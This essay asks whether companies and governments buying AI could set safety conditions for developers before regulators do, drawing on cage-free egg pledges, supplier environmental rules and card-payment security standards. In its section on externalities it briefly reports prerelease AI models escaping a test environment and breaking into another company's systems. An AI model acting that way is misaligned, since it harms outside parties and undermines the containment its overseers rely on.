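# Cage-free egg pledges and AI procurement: can buyers set safety standards for AI developers before regulators do?

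## How a buyer's requirement can act as a rule

A procurement standard is a condition that a supplier must meet before a buyer will purchase from it. Most such conditions concern price, quality or delivery. Some concern the supplier's treatment of people, animals or places that have no part in the sale, and when a large enough buyer sets one of these, suppliers may change their conduct much as they would under a law. From about 2015, for example, large food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, in most places before any law required it. Companies and governments that buy artificial intelligence could in principle set similar conditions for AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is an open question whether such conditions would make those developers safer, and do so sooner than regulators can.

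Rules of this kind are a form of what lawyers call private ordering, in which private parties make and enforce rules through contracts, memberships or purchasing instead of legislation. The law professor Steven Schwarcz, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2026, uses the term more narrowly, for governments that delegate regulatory authority to the private sector. Other forms need no government. Drahozal's *Private Ordering and International Commercial Arbitration* describes trade associations whose merchants opt out of the public courts and have industry arbitrators settle their disputes. A member who ignores an award risks expulsion. A government buyer fits the term awkwardly because it is not a private party, but when it writes a condition into a purchase contract, it acts as a customer, and the supplier can in principle refuse.

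### From purchase condition to rule

A buyer states a condition, the supplier changes its practice or loses the sale, someone checks whether the supplier complied, and the buyer acts on the findings.

*The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh, 2007) describes Wal-Mart's 2006 announcement that it planned to buy wild-caught fish for its North American shops only from fisheries certified by the Marine Stewardship Council, a private standard-setting body. To sell to Wal-Mart, a fishery had to meet the council's standard. The council's certification scheme covered checks on both the fishery and the firms that handled the fish afterwards. Wal-Mart could enforce the requirement without going to court, because it could stop buying. Vandenbergh also counts a firm's internal purchasing policy as a private rule if it determines which suppliers the firm uses, even if the policy doesn't appear in a contract.

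Buyers can check compliance in several ways. General Electric, which began putting environmental, health and safety terms into supplier contracts in 1997, sent its own employees to audit suppliers. Other buyers rely on third-party audits, carried out by a body that is neither the supplier nor the buyer. How well checking works depends largely on what inspectors can observe. Vandenbergh cites research by Ronald Mitchell on oil tankers, whose owners largely ignored a treaty that limited how much oily ballast water they could discharge at sea. Owners complied far more often with a requirement to install pollution-control equipment. One reason was that insurers and classification societies (private bodies that inspect ships) could add the equipment to their existing monitoring programmes, and a tanker without a certificate could not get insurance. Inspectors in port can also see whether a tanker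 has the equipment, but they cannot see an earlier discharge at sea.

### What buyers cannot see and do not pay for

Checking matters most for a credence good, a product with a quality that the buyer cannot judge even after using it. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new gearbox on the bill. Competition does little to keep sellers of such goods honest, because a cheated customer does not know to go elsewhere. Feddersen and Gilligan (2001), in *Saints and Markets*, built a game-theoretic model of a market in which an activist supplies the missing information. They found that the activist can sustain a market where firms compete on a quality that consumers never observe themselves. The result is theoretical, and it presumably depends on consumers believing the activist.

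The other difficulty is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. When someone buys petrol and drives to work, people along the road breathe the exhaust, and neither the driver nor the filling station compensates them. AI can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, according to press reports collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), prerelease OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A clause about product quality in a customer's contract would not have covered this incident, because OpenAI had not yet released the models, but a clause about how the developer tests its models might have.

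Would a customer want such a clause? Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the return that the firm expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ measures how much the firm dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects to gain 10 million dollars from an AI system, with a standard deviation of 4 million, and has a λ of 0.5. The system is then worth 8 million dollars to the bank. If an outside audit would halve the standard deviation, the value rises to 9 million, so the bank should pay up to a million for the audit. Now suppose that the audit would leave the bank's own returns as they were, but would make it less likely that a criminal elsewhere could use the same model to attack a hospital. E(X) covers only the firm's private returns. On this calculation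 the second audit is worth nothing to the bank, unless a lawsuit, a regulator or angry customers would bring the harm back into its accounts.

Published advice to AI buyers fits this reasoning fairly well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends contract terms that nearly all protect the buyer. They bar the provider from training on the customer's data, give the customer audit rights and an indemnity, and require the provider to report breaches in time for the customer to meet its own legal deadline, which is 72 hours under European data protection law.

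### When large buyers regulate their suppliers

And yet buyers do sometimes impose conditions that mainly benefit outsiders. Vandenbergh examined the published policies of 74 large firms in eight sectors, from discount retail to aluminium, and found that 53 percent set environmental requirements for suppliers. Those firms made 2.2 trillion of the group's 2.8 trillion dollars in sales. The figures date from the mid-2000s and rest on what firms chose to announce, which is a reason for some caution. Actual contracts looked thinner. Of 52 supply agreements that companies filed with the US securities regulator in the last quarter of 2001, 11 had environmental terms. Seven of those required compliance with environmental law, and only two demanded performance beyond it. (The filings cover only contracts important enough for a listed company to disclose, so the two samples are not strictly comparable.)

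Pressure from campaigners explains part of the pattern. The hardware chain Home Depot adopted its requirements after hundreds of protests by environmental groups. Its largest competitor, Lowe's, allegedly adopted its own after two phone calls. In seven of the eight sectors, the largest firm had set requirements, and campaigners had usually targeted the largest firms.

The political economist David Baron developed a theory of such campaigns, which he calls private politics. Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, models an activist who wants a firm to change its production practices. The activist's influence comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. A firm that concedes may look virtuous, so Baron distinguishes concessions made under threat from those made out of altruism or to increase profit. Baron (2012), in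 *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, considers cooperative as well as confrontational strategies. Baron (2003) advises activists choosing a target to ask whether the firm really produces negative externalities, such as pollution, and whether it has an image they can exploit.

Public image cannot be the only motive, though. In Vandenbergh's study, seven of the ten largest makers of industrial machinery set environmental requirements, although they have no shops and few household customers. None of the aluminium producers did. He suggests that buyers also have commercial motives. Wal-Mart wanted to keep selling fish for decades, so it needed the stocks to last. A big buyer may also gain by raising its rivals' costs, since a supplier that has invested in better nets is likely to charge all its customers more. Vandenbergh says he cannot weigh these motives against each other with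 his data.

Private buyers are also free of the World Trade Organization rules that limit how far a country can restrict imports because of how the goods were made, rather than what they are like on arrival. Governments may also be unable to act for domestic reasons. Vandenbergh (2013), in *Private Environmental Governance*, points out that the United States passed no major federal environmental statute between 1991 and 2012, and argues that private standards, monitoring and enforcement filled some of the gap.

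The 2007 evidence is weakest beyond first-tier suppliers, meaning those that sell directly to the firm. Vandenbergh found little sign that requirements reached any further. Ford, for instance, imposed its environmental requirement on first-tier suppliers but only encouraged second-tier suppliers to meet it.

### Where a condition can enter the AI supply chain

Many organisations that use AI have at least one other company between them and the developer that trained the model. One may be a cloud reseller. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure among the services through which other firms reach a developer's models, though some firms go to the developer directly. Another may be a software vendor that builds a product on the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which sell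 AI assistants for legal work. In that case, the enterprise customer, an organisation that buys access to AI models or to products built on them, would be a law firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. Recipients bear many of the externalities and may have no contract with anyone in the chain.

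A customer that buys directly from the developer can write a condition on the developer's conduct into their contract. The law firm can bind only the vendor, so its condition reaches the developer only if the vendor has obtained the same promise from the reseller or the developer. Lawyers use a flow-down clause for this, which obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. Cloud resellers and big software vendors are buyers too, and a condition that one of them set for a developer could benefit every customer further down the supply chain.

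A developer might not take much notice of a buyer's requirement. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that the few companies at the top may be able to act unilaterally in ways that affect everyone below them, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that developers can lock customers in by bundling their models with tools. Cen and colleagues mapped the industry from more than 13,000 public documents and found that the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for about 85 percent of the business ties that concerned AI models. This figure counts reported relationships, not money, and the search started from 36 model providers, so it is at best a rough guide to market power.

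Regulators can strengthen buyers' bargaining position by requiring them to put certain conditions in their contracts with suppliers. Reed and colleagues describe a British rule on outsourced IT under which a financial firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect more resistance over AI agents (systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal), because suppliers can hardly predict what they would be promising. Commercial secrecy will also be an obstacle, and buyers may not know what information to ask for.

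### Safety practices a buyer could require

Some of the practices that a buyer might demand have close relatives in other industries, several of which Moreira Tomei and colleagues discuss.

- **Testing before release.** The developer examines a new model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers can use it. The nearest parallel is the US process for many medical devices, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. An AI buyer could likewise refuse any model that had not met a set benchmark.
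- **Outside audit.** The video-call company Zoom hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, after its encryption came under criticism during the COVID-19 pandemic, and strengthened its encryption following their assessments.
- **Incident reporting.** The developer tells customers, and perhaps the public, when its systems cause harm or nearly do. Rules on testing before sale often come with a duty to report problems that appear afterwards.
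- **Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The US Department of Defense already grades its contractors' cybersecurity on three levels and requires verification.
- **Monitoring for misuse.** The developer watches for people who use its models for fraud, hacking or worse. Here the buyer would be asking for surveillance of customers, itself included.

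A buyer could also require a safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Any list of requirements has to account for model updates, because an audit of a model that the developer has since replaced is of limited use. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about cities as buyers, proposes that contracts list forbidden uses, provide for independent review where feasible, and set rules for updates, including when a city must reapprove a system or retire it.

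### Speed, strength and coverage

Comparing cases as different as eggs and software requires common measures. Speed is the time from the demand to an actual change in practice, not just a promise to change. Strength is how much the practice changes. Coverage is how much of the market the change reaches.

Vandenbergh judged supply contracts by similar criteria. He asked whether buyers had widely adopted a standard, whether its content was adequate, and whether suppliers carried it out. Adoption is close to coverage, while content and implementation both affect strength. Speed mattered less to him because he often dealt with harms that no government seemed likely to regulate soon. It matters much more for AI because legislators are already working on regulation.

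A buyer's requirement can cover nearly all suppliers but change little about what they do. Ford reported that by mid-2005, 99.5 percent of one group of its production suppliers held certificates under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. But ISO 14001 lets firms set their own environmental goals, which can be very low, so it is unclear how much the suppliers changed. Coverage figures can also mislead because they don't show which suppliers are covered. By the mid-2000s, certification schemes covered roughly 7 percent of the world's forests, but suppliers in rich countries adopted the best-known forestry standard more often than those in poor countries, where many of the most vulnerable forests are.

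## Cage-free egg pledges, the laws and what was delivered

A battery cage is a small wire cage in which several laying hens spend their whole productive lives. Harris Teeter, an American supermarket chain, still lets its egg suppliers give each caged hen as little as 67 square inches, less than a sheet of US letter paper (93.5 square inches), according to The Humane League's campaign site *Make Harris Teeter keep its word*. Cages spread because they were cheap to run. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) traces them to a Pennsylvania metalworker who in 1931 put 220 birds outdoors and 220 in cages, and found that the caged birds ate less and laid more. In cage-free housing, hens move freely inside a barn, with or without access to the outdoors.

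Eggs are a credence good with respect to housing, meaning that customers can't tell how a hen was kept even after eating her eggs. Cages also harm the hens, not the customers. Food companies therefore had little commercial reason of their own to ask farmers for cage-free eggs, and few did before 2015.

### How campaigners won the pledges

According to Bollard and Buckland, in 2012 the Humane Society of the United States had lost hope of a cage-free egg industry and backed a compromise bill in Congress that would have moved hens into larger "enriched" cages. The bill failed because pork producers opposed any federal law on farm animal welfare.

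Campaigners then concentrated on the companies that buy eggs. Farmers rarely change their barns unless a customer requires it, and one large restaurant chain or supermarket buys from many farms, as Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a research review from an animal-advocacy charity, explains. Bollard (2019), in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, counts more than 300 US food companies that promised between 2015 and 2017 to eliminate cages from their supply chains, which held over 240 million hens. Fewer than 50 full-time advocates won those promises, and he puts the cost to the egg industry at 7 to 9.5 billion dollars. (Bollard works on farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports such campaigns, so his figures are well informed but not neutral.)

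The timing of the pledges is hard to explain if the companies were acting purely on their own. Faunalytics describes a 2018 analysis by the charity Founders Pledge, which found that many large companies announced their pledges right after a campaign against them, sometimes in a joint press release with the campaigners. When campaigning paused, so did new pledges. This evidence comes from case studies, however, and rising public concern could have produced both the campaigns and the pledges.

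McDonald's made the most important early pledge, in September 2015. Strom (2015), in *McDonald's Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens*, reported that the company used about two billion eggs a year in the United States, a little more than 4 percent of national production. Other companies then moved faster. The Associated Press article *Wal-Mart pledges commitment to cage free eggs by 2025* reported that Target and Costco had made specific pledges by the time Walmart followed in April 2016, and that Walmart alone accounted for 25 percent of US grocery sales. The Humane Society predicted that Walmart's decision would effectively end the use of cages.

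### What the companies promised

McDonald's (2015) announced that it "will fully transition to cage-free eggs" at nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada within ten years. It set no conditions on price or supply, although less than 1% of the eggs it bought in the United States were then cage-free.

Walmart's pledge made similar headlines, but it was conditional from the start. The company said it would reach its 2025 goal based on "available supply, affordability and customer demand" (Fortune, 2016). WATTAgNet (2016), an egg-industry trade publication, noted that such pledges already usually included a caveat about supply, and that Walmart had added affordability and demand.

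All of these conditions depend partly on Walmart. Farmers decide how many barns to convert based on what their biggest customers order, and Walmart sets the shelf prices that its shoppers respond to. The conditions made the pledge closer to a forecast than a commitment. Walmart also softened its wording over time. In 2016 its chief sustainability officer spoke of a "commitment". By 2023 Walmart's *Animal Welfare* page described a goal that was also "subject to regulatory changes", and in the 2026 version Walmart calls it an "aspiration" that "was not achieved".

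Walmart did enforce a different egg requirement. In 2016 it told suppliers to get certified to the guidelines of United Egg Producers, the industry's trade group, or an equivalent standard, and said a third party would monitor them. Ten years later it reports that 100 percent of its shell egg suppliers comply with its general welfare standards. Those standards evidently permit cages, since about 70 percent of the shell eggs in its US stores still come from caged hens. Ford's suppliers followed the same pattern with ISO 14001.

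More than 1,000 cage-free pledges worldwide, about 40 percent of the total, came due in 2025. McDonald's gave itself ten years to meet that date when less than 10 percent of American laying hens lived outside cages, and new barns take time and money to build. The retailers seem largely to have copied one another, since Walmart's date matched those of Albertsons, Kroger and Supervalu. Faunalytics says companies often set a deadline under campaign pressure, or adopted one others were using, without working out how long the change would take.

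Bollard warned in 2019 that there would not be enough cage-free eggs if every buyer waited until the last year before the shared deadline. He urged companies to set milestones, and praised the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize for promising that four of its American chains would be cage-free by the end of 2022 and the other two by 2025. In December 2024 Ahold Delhaize postponed its deadline by seven years.

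### Pledges and laws on one timeline

In 2008, well before McDonald's made its promise, California voters passed Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens enough room to stand up, turn around and spread their wings. A 2010 statute extended the rule to shell eggs sold in California, wherever the hens lived. Both requirements applied from 2015. Neither law clearly banned cages, so producers could try to comply with larger ones.

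Massachusetts voters went further in November 2016 by approving a measure to require eggs sold in the state to be cage-free. California voters did the same in 2018 with Proposition 12. The table lists these and later laws alongside the pledges. The shares of hens in its last column come from *Egg Markets Overview* (2026), a weekly publication of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), except for the 2026 figure. That figure combines two other USDA counts from July.

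| Year | Companies | Voters, governments and courts | US hens cage-free at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | | California voters pass Proposition 2 | |
| 2012 | | EU ban on battery cages takes effect; enriched cages stay legal | 9.6% |
| 2015 | McDonald's pledges to go cage-free within ten years | California's space rules take effect for farms and for shell eggs on sale | 12.7% |
| 2016 | Walmart pledges, with conditions | Massachusetts voters pass a cage-free sales law | 13.4% |
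| 2018 | | California voters pass Proposition 12 | 17.8% |
| 2019 | | Washington, Oregon and Michigan pass sales bans | 23.4% |
| 2020–21 | | Colorado and Nevada pass sales bans | 33.6% (2021) |
| 2022 | | Sales bans start in California and Massachusetts | 33.4% |
| 2023 | | US Supreme Court upholds Proposition 12 | 38.5% |
| 2024 | Ahold Delhaize postpones its deadline by seven years | Sales bans in force in Washington, Oregon and Nevada | 38.7% |
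| 2025 | Largest group of pledges falls due | Sales bans in force in Michigan and Colorado; Nevada suspends its ban for 120 days; Arizona postpones its own by seven years | 45.8% |
| 2026 | Walmart reports that it missed its goal | EU plans to ban caged laying hens | about 48% (July) |

McDonald's and Walmart made their pledges before Massachusetts voted, and hundreds of companies had pledged before California passed Proposition 12. But shops in those two states had to stop selling eggs from caged hens in 2022, three years before most American pledges fell due, and shops in five more states had to do so by the start of 2025. A supermarket chain with a 2025 pledge and stores in Los Angeles therefore faced the legal deadline first. The laws also allowed less time than the ten years McDonald's had given itself. Proposition 12's cage-free rule took effect a little over three years after the vote,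 and the Massachusetts rule a little over five.

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling concerned pork, which Proposition 12 also covers. Pork producers argued that California, which imports nearly all its pork, was in effect regulating farms in other states. The court let the law stand. A sales ban can therefore change how suppliers in other states operate, as a large buyer's requirement can, but every shop in the state has to apply the ban.

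Sources give different numbers of states with bans because they count different things. A production ban stops farmers in the state from caging hens, while a sales ban stops shops in the state from selling eggs from caged hens, wherever the farm is. Bollard and Buckland counted seven states with sales bans in June 2025, which fits California, Massachusetts, Washington, Oregon, Michigan, Colorado and Nevada. The Humane League's *DID THESE COMPANIES KEEP THEIR PROMISES?* (2026) counts ten states with bans on production, sale or both. The other three are Arizona, which has postponed its rule, and Rhode Island and Utah, which ban only production. Faunalytics mentions Ohio as an eleventh, but Ohio only stops new farms from installing battery cages. For most purposes the seven sales bans matter most, because shops in a state with only a production ban can still buy eggs from caged hens in other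 states.

Opponents have tried several times to overturn the state laws at the federal level. The King Amendment, a proposal in Congress to stop states from imposing such standards on farm products from other states, had failed by 2019. Bollard wrote that year that thirteen states were still trying to defeat the California and Massachusetts laws in federal court. In 2025 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Brooke Rollins, pressed Congress to overturn all state bans on the sale of eggs from caged hens. No state has ever repealed a cage-free law, according to The Humane League, although Arizona's long delay has much the same effect for now.

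In Europe, the law changed before most companies made their pledges. The EU's 2012 ban ended the old battery cage but left enriched cages legal, so European companies that promised cage-free eggs were going beyond the law. The European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose a full phase-out of cages, but it missed that deadline. In November 2026, the EU included a plan to ban caged laying hens in its Livestock Strategy (Harvey, 2026, *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*). The plan is still some way from becoming law, and farmers will presumably get years to comply. In December 2025, the British government promised to consult on phasing out enriched cages in England.

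### What the companies delivered

The cage-free share of the American flock that lays eggs for eating rose from 12.7 percent at the end of 2015 to 45 percent in May 2025 and about 48 percent in July 2026. The latest share is based on USDA's (2026) estimate of 148.8 million cage-free hens and the total flock of 312 million in USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). Some accounts, such as Faunalytics', show a steeper rise because they start from 6 percent in 2015. Lincoln Daily News' *Wal-Mart to switch to cage-free egg supply chain by 2025* reported a United Egg Producers estimate with the same percentage, which probably leaves out organic hens, which USDA counts as cage-free.

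The change also looks hard to reverse. At the world's largest poultry trade show in 2024, almost all the makers of hen housing told Bollard they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. American egg producers have reported no plans for new caged barns since 2021, according to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026).

This still falls well short of what the companies promised. One researcher cited by Faunalytics estimated that 75 percent of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges. From the end of 2015 to the end of 2025, the industry achieved a little over half of the increase needed to reach that share.

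The pledge counts look better, at least until 2025. By July of that year, companies had met 92 percent of the pledges worldwide that were due in 2024 or earlier, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups. In February 2026 the tracking site Chicken Watch showed that companies had met only 64 percent of the pledges due in 2025 or earlier. This second figure includes the older pledges, most of which companies had already met, so the rate for those due in 2025 itself must be lower still. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming found that companies had fulfilled 48 percent of the 415 commitments it tracked with a 2025 deadline, as Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* reported. Across all 852 commitments in its survey, companies had pushed back 61 deadlines, removed another 29 and withdrawn 50 pledges entirely. (In 2019 Karolina Sarek of the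 organisation Charity Entrepreneurship had looked at companies' record on earlier promises, and concluded that just under half would keep new animal welfare pledges.)

The 92 percent is a share of companies, so a chain of thirty cafés counts as much as Walmart. According to an older USDA estimate, which Bollard quoted in 2019, retailers accounted for 81 percent of the eggs covered by pledges. By that estimate, if every restaurant, hotel and food manufacturer had kept its pledge in full, together they would have switched only 19 percent of the pledged eggs.

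Some of the biggest buyers kept their promises. McDonald's was 33 percent cage-free in 2019 and reached 100 percent before its deadline. Costco, the target of a major campaign in 2015, raised the cage-free share of its egg sales from 26 percent that year to 89 percent in 2019, and has since completed the switch. Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey have also reached 100 percent.

Most of the large supermarket chains did not meet their pledges. Walmart's US stores were 14 percent cage-free in 2019 and 30.4 percent by the end of its 2026 financial year, though its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, reached 67 percent. Kroger and Target each appeared to be at 25 percent or more in mid-2025. Humane World for Animals noted in July 2026 that Kroger had failed to meet its 2025 commitment, and in November The Humane League was running television advertisements against Harris Teeter, which Kroger owns. Campaigners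 have no contract with these companies to enforce, so their main sanction is publicity. It has worked before. Marriott postponed a 2015 pledge and Hilton only partly met its own, and after new campaigns both made broader promises on tighter schedules.

Leading US restaurant and convenience chains took an average of 6.57 years to fulfil their cage-free pledges, according to Humane League data that Faunalytics cites. The average leaves out supermarkets and presumably any chain that hasn't finished, so it understates the time for the whole market.

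Restaurants had an easier task than supermarkets in at least one respect, because a diner ordering an Egg McMuffin isn't offered a cheaper one made with an egg from a caged hen. Cage-free eggs also cost only a little more to produce. Bollard and Buckland put the difference at 19 cents a dozen in 2025, or about 1.6 cents an egg. For the two billion eggs that McDonald's bought each year in the United States, this comes to about 32 million dollars, or a little over 2,000 dollars per restaurant.

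### Demand, price and bird flu

Companies that missed their deadlines mostly blamed weak demand, high prices or short supply. Kroger says the cage-free share of the eggs its customers buy "has increased slowly". Bollard and Buckland answer that Kroger promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens, not to wait for customers to stop buying them. Costco, Amazon, Trader Joe's and Whole Foods have stopped, and Kroger sells only cage-free eggs in the seven states that require it.

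Some evidence does support Kroger. In one US study, 55 percent of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs, while 26 percent would pay $2.51 more per dozen and 19 percent would pay $3.74 more. Shoppers are also bad at holding supermarkets to their promises. In one survey, 46 percent of a grocery chain's customers said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the chain broke a cage-free pledge, but in another, 56 percent of egg buyers did not know whether their own store had made one.

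In its defence, Target says that cage-free eggs cost significantly more and that conventional eggs are the cheapest protein it offers to families. When Bollard and Buckland checked prices at a Target in Chicago in June 2025, the cheapest dozen from caged hens cost $2.99 and the cheapest cage-free dozen $4.69, a gap of $1.70. The difference in production cost was 19 cents, so $1.51 of the gap had some other cause. In Michigan, where shops may not sell eggs from caged hens, Target was selling a cage-free dozen for $2.99.

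They found the same pattern at every other supermarket chain they checked. In most states the premium for cage-free eggs ranged from $1 at Kroger to $2.50 at Publix, but there was no premium where only cage-free eggs were legal. They attribute the premium to shops taking a higher margin on cage-free eggs because some customers will pay it. Where the law removes the cheaper alternative, shops have to price cage-free eggs for all customers, and they earn their premium on organic or pasture-raised eggs instead.

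These shelf prices are a small sample from one moment, when bird flu had disturbed the market, but wholesale data from 2026 are consistent with them. In mid-July the average advertised price was $1.02 a dozen for eggs from caged hens and $2.65 for cage-free, according to USDA. The wholesale gap was far smaller. Cartoned eggs for delivery to shops cost $1.05 in New York and $1.40 on the benchmark for California, where the law requires cage-free eggs. For one week in late March, loose eggs that met California's rules cost 90 cents wholesale, less than the national price of $1.17 for caged eggs.

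The July figures also suggest why a supermarket might hesitate to give up eggs from caged hens. The advertised price of $1.02 is slightly below the New York wholesale price, which fits Bollard's view that shops use these eggs as a loss leader, an item sold at little or no profit to draw people in. A chain that gave them up alone would lose that draw while its competitors kept it, whereas a sales ban removes it for all of them at once. Even so, Costco managed without a law in most of its states.

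Bird flu is the weakest of the excuses. US Foods and Chick-fil-A both cited it, but neither had made much progress before the outbreak reached American flocks in 2022. The supply of eggs from caged hens has also fallen further since then than the cage-free supply. In the first three months of 2026, farmers lost 7.8 percent of the caged flock to the disease but only 1.8 percent of the non-organic cage-free flock. The risk was not new either. When McDonald's made its pledge in 2015, farmers were only starting to rebuild after what was then the worst outbreak in US history (Baertlein and Ramakrishnan, 2015, *McDonald's in U.S., Canada to use only cage-free eggs by 2025*).

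In a survey of large US egg producers published in January 2025, 49 percent expected no shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected only brief shortages. The average retail price of eggs had dropped from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen by early 2026 (Agri-Pulse, 2026). *Cal-Maine halts egg production at Florida plant after bird flu outbreak* (Zimmerman, 2026) reported that the industry had too many eggs in November, when bird flu returned to a Florida farm. Supply therefore can't explain why Walmart and Kroger still sell eggs from caged hens wherever they legally can.

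The supply argument is stronger when it takes account of producers' decisions. Some egg producers halted their conversion plans before 2019 because they saw too little demand, and others installed hybrid systems that can switch between caged and cage-free. Producers were waiting for firm orders while buyers waited for supply. A large buyer can resolve this by committing in advance to a set volume, but a pledge that depends on "available supply" doesn't include that commitment.

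### How much of the change did the laws cause?

Laws and pledges pushed the industry in the same direction during the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The best statistical evidence in Faunalytics comes from a study of 44 countries over 13 years. After accounting for cage-free legislation, each new corporate commitment was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens in cage-free housing. If this average held for the roughly 300 American pledges of 2015 to 2017, they would account for about 10 points of the 35-point rise since 2015. This estimate is crude because American pledges include some enormous buyers, and because a country where the public cares more about hens may get more pledges and more cage-free barns without one causing the other.

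A similarly rough calculation suggests that the laws could account for slightly over half of the national increase in cage-free hens since 2015. The seven states with sales bans have about 78 million residents, a little under a quarter of the country. If they eat eggs at the national rate, supplying them takes about 71 million hens. If 13 percent of those hens were already cage-free, the national share in 2015, the bans would have required about 62 million more. The true effect could be smaller, because some shops in those states would have switched anyway, or larger, if farmers who converted for California sold their surplus elsewhere.

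USDA's yearly counts show that farmers added about 7.5 million cage-free hens a year between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, when many pledges were in place but only one state had passed a cage-free sales law. Over the next three years they added about 17 million a year. Those years run almost exactly from Proposition 12's passage to the start of its cage-free rule, so farmers were probably building for the California market. About two thirds of the increase since 2015 came before any cage-free sales ban was in force, but a ban affects construction from the day it passes.

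The pledges may also have helped the laws along. A farmer who has paid for new barns to supply McDonald's gains if competitors have to do the same, much as Vandenbergh suggested that a big buyer may gain by raising its rivals' costs. In a survey that The Humane League cites, 63 percent of farmers supported laws like Proposition 12 and none opposed them. Support was less steady in Michigan, where egg producers accepted a cage ban in 2009 but lobbied to delay it ten years later. Their trade association now says that they are fully cage-free and that egg costs have stayed low.

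The laws seem to have mattered most in supermarkets. Restaurants such as McDonald's switched in every state, so sales bans in seven states can't be the main reason. Walmart, Kroger and Target sell only cage-free eggs where the law requires it and still sell both kinds elsewhere. Bollard and Buckland, who have reason to credit the pledges, concede that such companies' progress may be mainly due to the state laws. This is a large concession, since retailers held about four fifths of the pledged eggs.

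Multinational companies made the same promise for countries with very different laws and egg supplies. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release that draws on company reports, Unilever reports 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 percent, for 2023, and it has said it will end its global pledge. The hotel group IHG says 99.2 percent of its US hotels, including some that serve no eggs, met its commitment in 2025, while none in Greater China did. The law is only one possible reason for the gap, since Western campaigners have been working longer and Western farmers have more cage-free barns. Hilton reports 100 percent cage-free eggs at its managed hotels in the Philippines and more than 95 percent in Malaysia and Thailand, although none of these countries has banned cages.

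## Card-payment security rules and supplier audits in software

Checking how a software supplier protects customer data is harder than checking whether a farm cages its hens. A supermarket can send someone to look at the farm, but a company can't watch how its supplier protects the data, and a weakness may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Private parties have still set security standards for such systems, with mixed results.

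### How the card networks' rules reach a shop

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Its twelve main requirements include encrypting card data sent over public networks, limiting which employees can see it, and regularly testing systems for weaknesses. According to the encyclopedia article *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB handled card security separately before they adopted a common standard in 2004. In 2006 the card companies founded a council, which maintains the standard.

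The PCI Security Standards Council said in 2018 that it has no part in enforcement, which depends on contracts. To take cards, a shop needs an agreement with an acquiring bank, which processes the payments and has its own agreement with the card network. InfoLawGroup's *The New Path to PCI Liability* (2008) describes such a chain of contracts in a case that began before PCI DSS applied. The retailer BJ's Wholesale Club had a contract with Fifth Third Bank, which had promised Visa that it would comply with Visa's own security programme, so Visa could put pressure on BJ's through the bank.

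Merchants can do the same to their own suppliers with a flow-down clause. InfoLawGroup's *The Legal Implications, Risks and Problems of the PCI Data Security Standard* (2008) advised merchants to make service providers pay any fine their failures caused. Card rules probably reach further down the supply chain than the environmental requirements Vandenbergh studied, because each party may have to pay the one above it when a party below breaks the rules.

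However, card networks sell shops access to a payment system rather than buying from them, so PCI DSS is a condition of access, not strictly a procurement standard. A shop can turn away one demanding customer far more easily than it can stop taking cards.

Merchants must prove their compliance every year or every quarter, and the method depends on how many transactions they handle. The largest need a report from a trained assessor, while small ones can usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

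### Fines, fraud losses and complaints

The card companies publish no schedule of fines. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry reports of fines from 5,000 to 100,000 dollars a month. A small shop would struggle to pay even the lower figure for long, but twelve months at the top rate would cost a company with Meta's revenue, about 135 billion dollars a year, less than a thousandth of one percent of that revenue. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of revenue.

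The bill after a breach can be much larger. Card networks charge the merchant's bank for the costs of the breach, and the bank usually passes the charge on to the merchant. The law firm BCLP says these charges are often a merchant's greatest financial liability after a breach. Manatt's *PCI DSS and Card Brands* warns that a merchant can also lose the ability to take cards. That would close many shops, since Americans make more than half of their retail purchases by card.

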